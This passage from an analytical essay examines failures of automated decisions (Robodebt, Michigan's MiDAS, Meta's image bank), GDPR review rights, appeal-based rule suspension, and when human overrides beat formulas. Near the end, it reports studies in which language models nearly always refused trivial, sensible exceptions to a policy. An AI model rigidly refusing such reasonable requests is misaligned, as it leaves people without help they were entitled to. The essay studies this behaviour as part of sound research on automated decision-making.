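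The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues in a second department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It concluded that the other four people referred by the royal commission had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and said it had too little admissible evidence for criminal charges.

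The 95% and 40% figures reflect flaws in the procedure, which would have produced a great many false demands even under honest managers. The unread ruling and the misled Ombudsman were failures of the institution, and they help explain why averaging continued for 32 months after the March 2017 ruling. Most of the people targeted by the scheme were targeted after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the royal commission. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence of how quickly appeals could correct a rule in an organisation that wanted to know about its mistakes.

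The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions with wider implications. The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle. Publication seems more important, because it doesn't depend on the department's willingness to act.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

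The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a US federal appeals court summarised the plaintiffs' description of how it worked. The system sent a questionnaire to the person's online account and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. But many of the accused had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked the account.

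The state later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that nobody had appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

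In total, about 44,100 of the 62,784 cases were reversed, or 70%. Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the combined total, had gone through the appeals process. For every case that someone appealed, there were about nine wrong findings that nobody appealed. In Michigan, the lack of appeals clearly didn't mean that the decisions were sound, though people sometimes read it that way.

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%. This comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 85% figure is better for fully automated findings because it includes all those that nobody had appealed.

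The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to the accused because Michigan's penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment.

Many of the other reversals involved averaging again. An employer reported someone's wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them over all 13 weeks, so a person who lost their job in week five appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved:

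| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| The agency contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Uneven wages are normal for people who have just lost a job, so the 72% were not really exceptions. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging, and the agency then reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of these people may have worked while claiming, but the agency couldn't prove it. The cases involving late information and those without any overpayment look more like true exceptions.

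Staff involvement was associated with a much lower reversal rate, 44% instead of 85%, although the computer may have sent staff stronger cases. The 72% also shows that staff who apply a faulty rule make much the same mistakes as the software. The 15% is more encouraging, because in those cases the agency found the error just by asking the claimant.

There is less evidence that Michigan officials hid the problem. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 but took two more years to finish its review. In April 2016, state auditors found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17 (2016). The Associated Press (2017) counted at least five critical state audits of the agency since 2011, though some criticism concerned other matters, such as how it pursued employers who owed money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment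 Insurance Agency* (2022), almost seven years after the automated findings stopped, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process.

### One cartoon in an image bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon styled as the national police crest, in which three officers beat a person lying on the ground. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it sixteen months later because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks. These banks hold images that human reviewers have judged to break Meta's rules, and software can automatically remove any post that matches one. A reviewer had wrongly decided that this cartoon belonged in the bank.

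The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, published its ruling on the case in September 2022. It found that 215 users had appealed to Meta against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of them had succeeded. Meta still left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the software could keep removing the cartoon from other users' posts.

These users got through the first three steps. They knew their post was gone, believed the removal was wrong, and could contest it. The people who decided appeals could restore a post, but apparently nothing connected their decisions to the bank.

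Unlike irregular incomes in Robodebt, the cartoon may have been a rare exception, since it was a single wrong entry in the bank. Nobody outside Meta can say how many other entries were wrong, and the Board found that Meta didn't measure the banks' accuracy for each of its content policies. A reviewer who misjudges one post normally affects one user, but once the image was in the bank, the software repeated the mistake for everyone who had posted the same picture.

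The Board's findings mostly concern how Meta designed the procedure, and they describe nothing like the concealment in Robodebt. But Meta had 211 successful appeals in its records and no process that required anyone to review them together.

### The right to a human under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable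 safeguards.

Other articles require organisations to tell people about this kind of decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Together these rights address the first three steps of a complaint. A patient like C could learn that software had refused him, ask which facts it had used and have a person correct the BMI.

The human review happens only if someone asks for it, so it will miss anyone who doesn't read the letter or doesn't realise the decision is wrong. If people in the EU used the right as rarely as people in Michigan appealed, about 93% of such decisions would never get a human review. When a reviewer overturns one person's result, Article 22 doesn't require the organisation to change the rule or look for others in the same position. An introductory passage in the GDPR urges organisations to correct the causes of inaccuracies and minimise errors,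 but it isn't binding in itself.

The word "solely" in Article 22 limits the right further. An organisation could argue that the article would not cover the 22,589 Michigan cases that went to an investigator, although the state later reversed 44% of them. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap somewhat in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

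Even a reviewer who takes the request seriously may check only whether the software applied the rule correctly. The software did so for patient B, and in most Robodebt cases the averaging was arithmetically correct. The royal commission called Robodebt a systemic failure on which "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression".

### Letting appeals suspend a rule

An organisation can treat a successful appeal as evidence about the rule as well as the individual case. After the cartoon case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess any image in its banks with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal, and that it tell the Board which rates trigger a review. Other organisations could do the same if they record which rule decided each case. They could automatically suspend a rule when the share of appeals that succeed reaches a set level, and have people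 decide the affected cases until someone has examined the rule.

The right threshold depends on how often appeals normally succeed. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. The table gives the chance that two possible triggers would suspend a rule on the basis of ten appeals, assuming that the appeals are independent:

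| Long-run overturn rate | Suspend at 6 of 10 | Suspend at 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (assumed normal rate) | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 41% (normal rate in Michigan) | 18% | 1.5% |
| 70% (faulty rule) | 85% | 38% |
| 98% (the cartoon) | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

If 20% of appeals normally succeed, six successes out of ten is a good trigger for suspending a rule. But if 41% normally succeed, the same trigger would suspend a sound rule in almost one in five batches of ten appeals. That trigger would almost certainly have caught the cartoon within its first ten appeals, when over 200 were still to come.

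False alarms also add up when an organisation repeats the check. A rule with a normal overturn rate of 41% and 500 appeals a year is checked in 50 batches, so even the stricter trigger has about a 52% chance of wrongly suspending it within the year. The organisation can use larger batches, or a statistical bound designed for repeated checks, like the one Li and colleagues developed.

Suspending a rule by mistake is usually affordable if the suspension is short. For a rule that decides 10,000 claims a month, a week of manual decisions at $5 each costs about $11,500. A few successful appeals should be enough to suspend a rule, because people may rarely appeal even when a rule is harmful. Counting only successful appeals also prevents an organised campaign of weak ones from suspending a sound rule.

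An overturn rate can reveal mass errors or a wrong entry in an image bank, but not a rare exception to an otherwise sound rule. Suppose, as before, that one applicant in 5,000 can't take the cheaper drug for medical reasons. In a run of 100,000 applicants, 20 people like patient B are then wrongly refused, and two of them appeal successfully. If another 298 people appeal against the same rule and lose, the overturn rate is 0.7%, far too low to trigger a review.

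To find the other 18, someone has to read why the two appeals succeeded and ask whether the same reason could apply to others. The insurer could then search for refused patients with a BMI of 30 or more who had not tried the cheaper drug, and have a model or a person check their charts for a medical reason for not trying it. This takes more work than calculating a rate, but two successful appeals are enough to start the search. A random audit of 1,000 claims would probably not include any of the 20.

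An organisation that doesn't want to suspend a rule can keep its overturn rate low by settling strong cases before anyone rules on them. In February 2019, a woman named Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated the debt five days later. The royal commission found that the department aimed to avoid a court ruling on averaging. Settlements and voluntary recalculations should therefore count as successful appeals if they change the original result.

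People who rely on a rule to meet their savings targets are also badly placed to decide whether to suspend it. The commission recommended that Australia consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. That body could receive the overturn rates directly and check that a suspension took effect.

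## Whether case-by-case judgement would have caught the exception

Someone who reads each case can notice facts that a script doesn't check, but may also make mistakes that the script would have avoided. The manual checks that Robodebt replaced would have prevented many of the errors that income averaging caused. In Michigan, however, investigators took part in thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed.

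### What general rules get wrong

The argument for judgement goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that every law is general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so lawmakers settle for what is usually right. He says that someone who meets a case the lawmaker overlooked should decide it as the lawmaker would have if they had known about it. He calls this correction equity. Patient B, whose kidney disease rules out the cheaper drug, needs this kind of correction, since the insurer would presumably have exempted people like her if anyone had thought of them.

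In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. A town that bans vehicles from its park has chosen quiet over cars and buses, but it may never have considered whether quiet also matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". Drafters can reduce it by defining "vehicle" very precisely, though they then settle the unforeseen cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

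Whoever writes a script decides in advance how it will treat every case it can process. A park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles may hesitate over a toy car and ask someone, but a script returns a set result for each type of vehicle the programmer listed and a default for everything else.

A rule can also be perfectly clear and still give a bad result. Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined a station that bans sleeping to keep people from living there, and a passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers this to Hart's park example because the passenger is undeniably asleep. The ban is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers a case it shouldn't, and under-inclusive, because it misses someone who has spread out a blanket for the night but is still awake. The insurer's approval rules have both faults, since they cover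 patient A, who had pancreatitis while taking the drug, and miss patient B.

Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether a rule applied without knowing its purpose. His example was a group that wants to put an army truck, as a war memorial, in a park where vehicles are banned. Schauer replies that the example is puzzling only because a truck plainly is a vehicle. If the group wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would think of the ban. People can therefore know what a rule requires and still ask whether to follow it.

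Following the rule is sometimes better even when the result looks wrong. Schauer (1988) argues in *Formalism* that the language of rules can restrict decision-makers and sometimes should. If officials may depart from a rule whenever they think they have a good reason, they will also depart from it when they are mistaken.

Hart's account suggests that a fixed procedure suits decisions where one fact nearly always outweighs everything else. His example is the rule against killing, whose exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to describe. Where the circumstances vary too much, the law uses a vague standard such as "reasonable care" and leaves the courts to apply it. A script can safely check whether a policy was in force on the day of a fire, but it is much less suited to deciding whether the owner had taken reasonable care to prevent one.

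### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957). Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then abandon the 90% estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data used to build it.

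Meehl nevertheless favoured formulas, because people treat too many cases as exceptions like the broken leg. A headache or a wet evening might also seem like a reason to expect the professor to stay at home, but plenty of people go out anyway. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who can override a formula overturn more of its correct conclusions than its wrong ones.

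*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviews 136 studies that compared people's predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or another mechanical method. It reports that the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. People's level of experience made no real difference, and they did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

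These are averages over all cases, and an exception that occurs once in 5,000 cases barely affects them. A doctor could recognise every broken leg and still be less accurate overall than the formula because of small mistakes in ordinary cases. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against replacing a good formula with unaided judgement, but it doesn't show which handles rare exceptions better.

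Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied overrides of a hiring test in *Discretion in Hiring*. Fifteen firms with low-skilled service jobs introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and new employees then stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still override the test by choosing a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who did this more often hired employees who tended to leave sooner. This suggests that managers were not mostly acting on useful information the test had missed. The result concerns the average override, so some overrides may still have been right.

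People may override too often partly because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a formula's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, such as which students will succeed, and automation bias, the opposite problem, in diagnosis, such as identifying a failed machine part. People may lose faith in forecasting formulas because even the best one is visibly wrong in many cases. If so, an insurer's staff might override a fraud forecast too readily and a reading of a medical chart too rarely.

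### Call workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied people who had good reason to override a tool's recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities would remove a child from the home or that someone would report the family again. If the removal part of the score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

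A technical fault set some of the score's inputs to zero, but most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the tool should have displayed and compared them with the workers' decisions. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

Workers investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those given the label by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest.

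The investigation results suggest that these were good decisions. In an investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and after 15% of the others.

The call workers knew what the caller had said, which the score did not include. They could also look up the county's records, which contained a family's correct history even when the tool had received a zero. They had learned to use those records before the tool existed, and people who start the job with a score already on the screen may never get that practice.

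The study mostly measures success by agreement with the corrected score, which can also be wrong. It looks back at past decisions, so it can't show which of the workers' advantages mattered most. The workers still investigated more than half of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more, so an unnecessary investigation may have taken the place of a useful one.

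The workers corrected many individual cases but apparently didn't find the fault. They saw only the score, not the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed those values, though they might also have trusted the values and stopped checking the original records.

The hiring managers and the call workers had different kinds of extra knowledge. A manager usually adds an impression from an interview, and interviews did not help the people in the studies Grove and colleagues collected. The call workers had the facts that the formula was supposed to use but hadn't received. Their success is a better argument for giving reviewers the original records than for trusting reviewers' intuition.

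Reviewers may also correct mistakes in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. The call workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low.

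### When overriding helps

A simple condition shows when overrides do more good than harm. Let $e$ be the share of cases that are exceptions. A reviewer correctly overrides a share $h$ of the exceptions and wrongly overrides a share $f$ of the ordinary cases. Rescuing an exception is worth $V$, and spoiling an ordinary case costs $K$. Out of $N$ cases, the reviewer rescues $Neh$ and spoils $N(1-e)f$, so overriding helps when

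$$e \times h \times V > (1-e) \times f \times K$$

Dividing both sides by $e \times f \times V$ gives

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{K}{V}$$

The left side measures how selective the reviewer is. The right side grows as exceptions become rarer, so a reviewer who is selective enough for one set of cases may do harm in another.

Calculating when a reviewer should override the procedure is similar to calculating when to query a claim. But a wrong query cost only $20, because a senior colleague rechecked the claim. When the reviewer's decision is final, a wrong override can cost as much as the mistake it was meant to prevent.

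Take the 2,016 flagged claims from earlier, of which 16 are exceptions. Suppose that the reviewer correctly overrides 70% of the exceptions and wrongly overrides 2% of the ordinary claims, and that $V$ and $K$ are both $2,000. For overriding to help, the reviewer must be at least 125 times as likely to override an exception as an ordinary claim:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{16} = 125 \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.02} = 35$$

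The reviewer is only 35 times as likely, so the overrides do more harm than good. The insurer could instead require a colleague to confirm each override. Suppose that the colleague confirms 80% of the correct overrides and 5% of the wrong ones:

| Who decides | Exceptions rescued | Ordinary claims spoiled | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer alone | 11.2 | 40 | −$57,600 |
| The reviewer, then a colleague | 9.0 | 2 | +$13,900 |

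The reviews cost about $10,300 at $5 each, which leaves a gain of about $3,600. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a reason that misled the reviewer may also mislead the colleague.

The harm done by each kind of error matters as much as the reviewer's skill. A wrong refusal of treatment could easily do four times as much harm as an unnecessary payment. If so, the reviewer would need to be only about 31 times as likely to override the procedure in an exceptional case as in an ordinary one. Even the reviewer working alone would then do slightly more good than harm, before counting the cost of the reviews.

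The averages also hide differences between reasons for overriding. Very few people go to the cinema on the day they break a leg, so a reviewer who overrides only for facts like that will almost never change a correct decision to a wrong one. An insurer could accept "the chart shows she can't take the cheaper drug" as a reason and reject "the claimant sounded evasive". If reviewers record their reasons and someone later checks a sample of the outcomes, the insurer can apply the condition to each reason separately.

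### Exceptions written into the rules

The same condition applies to an AI model that reads every case. Some exceptions are part of the rules, so the model only has to apply them correctly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested this in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) with 225 invented cases covering two requirements for British citizenship, a made-up law on spacecraft crews and a made-up construction insurance policy. The models received the full rules and a list of facts about each case, and had to decide whether the person qualified or the policy paid. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

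The spacecraft law has a chain of exceptions:

- A pilot needs at least 500 flight hours and a licence.
- People aged 60 or over don't need these, unless the mission goes into orbit.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and GPT-5.4 got all of them right. For example, Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, although the last rule exempts him. Simpson and colleagues reran each of its seven failed cases ten times, and it got none of the 70 right. On simpler rules without such chains, the leading models made no mistakes.

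The researchers then told Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently. Its wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but its wrong acceptances rose from zero to 20. By the override condition, this change is worthwhile only if a wrong rejection is nearly seven times as bad as a wrong acceptance. The balance would probably be worse in ordinary use, where exceptions are rarer than in this test. The researchers tried only one such instruction, so another might work better.

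By April, many of the failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right under the same name and with the same prompt, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got them all right when set to low reasoning effort, which made it work through each case before answering. At its default setting, it answered immediately and failed one case, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also failed.

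All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, which develops a rule-based alternative similar to the system in *Compiled AI*. The Aethis system got all 225 cases right, but it ran the same rules that the researchers had coded as the answer key. As they acknowledge, the perfect score therefore doesn't show that the code matched the law. They also designed some of the spacecraft cases after seeing how models failed. However, they published their data and withdrew an earlier finding about reasoning effort that they couldn't reproduce.

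A more informative test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. A model picked out the facts and code applied the rule. This combination got 94.8% right, compared with 92.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 on their own. The advantage was clearest on rules with several conditions. On the six kinds of question the researchers picked at random, the difference from either model could be due to chance.

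Results from other recent tests differ on which mistake is more common. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), models missed an applicable exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and invoked an inapplicable one in 1.3%. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested whether models could apply a written policy to conversations. When the policy contained exceptions, they were the main source of errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't.

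A model that wrongly invoked an exception in 1.3% of 100,000 claims would mishandle about 1,300 of them, in a run with only 20 real exceptions. The rate for ordinary claims should be much lower, because *ContextAdapt* deliberately includes cases that nearly qualify. But it would have to be below 0.02% for the model to mishandle fewer claims than there are real exceptions.

The length of the rulebook also affects how strictly a model applies each rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether a response broke a rule, showing them either that rule alone or all 57 rules. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and models were generally more lenient when they saw the full set. Many of the largest changes were in style rules such as "Be warm", but models also became more lenient about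 a rule on preventing imminent real-world harm. A model that reads each claim with the whole policy manual may therefore excuse a violation it would have caught if given one rule at a time.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

No written exception covers patients A and B, so a model would have to recognise that the rule gives the wrong result. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared models from four developers with 303 people in situations where strictly following a policy made little sense. In one, a friend had set a price limit for flour, and it cost one cent more. The models nearly always refused to make an exception, however small the violation. People refused less often overall, and even less often when the violation was minor.

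*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports more favourable results. The researchers asked models whether someone had broken a rule, and the models' answers depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording, much as people's answers do. This was also true of cheaper models and when the researchers varied the instructions.

The two results are compatible, because a model can understand what a rule is for and still refuse to depart from it. The models in both studies are now old, so the rates may have changed. An insurer may want a model to refuse, since a model free to make exceptions will also make some bad ones. The open field proposed for patient A would let the model apply the rule to patient B and still leave the decision about an exception to a person.

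### Variation between runs

A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can produce different answers. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the scripts a model writes. They sent ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times, taken from a 2016 statistics competition. Each time, it had to write one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets.

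Three of the scripts didn't run. Eight others were about as accurate as the middle-ranking entries from human experts. Five had extreme errors. In the two worst, the typical error was more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, while an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large. Perrett and colleagues traced the extreme errors to subtle conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly.

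An organisation that asks for only one script gets one of these 20 and applies it to every case. If a model reads each case separately instead, a random mistake in one case doesn't carry over to the next, and repeating the question can help. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of being right on every case. The majority of three answers is then right with a probability of

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

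Now suppose that the model is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the other 10%. Its accuracy is the same, but the majority of three answers, or even of a hundred, is still right only 90% of the time. Opus 4.6 behaved like this on its seven failed spacecraft cases in March.

For the insurer, the second kind of error is much worse. Suppose that 20 applicants are like patient B. If a model had an 80% chance of identifying each one, and its errors were independent, it would miss about four and almost certainly not all 20. But the same model processes all 20 charts with the same instructions, so if it misinterprets why one patient hasn't tried the cheaper drug, it will probably misinterpret the rest too. It would then do no better than the script on these patients, and cost far more. Twenty human reviewers would be less likely to all make the same mistake, unless they had learned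 the same faulty rule, like the Michigan staff who averaged people's wages.

Adding a model from another company doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 all failed the insurance case, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the wrong answer.

A model can also change while an organisation is using it. According to Simpson and colleagues, nobody had announced a new version of Opus 4.6 between March and April. An applicant rejected in March might have been accepted a month later on identical facts, and nobody would have told him. An organisation can guard against this by regularly running a set of known exceptions through the model. If the model starts to get one of them right, the organisation should reopen earlier refusals of the same kind.
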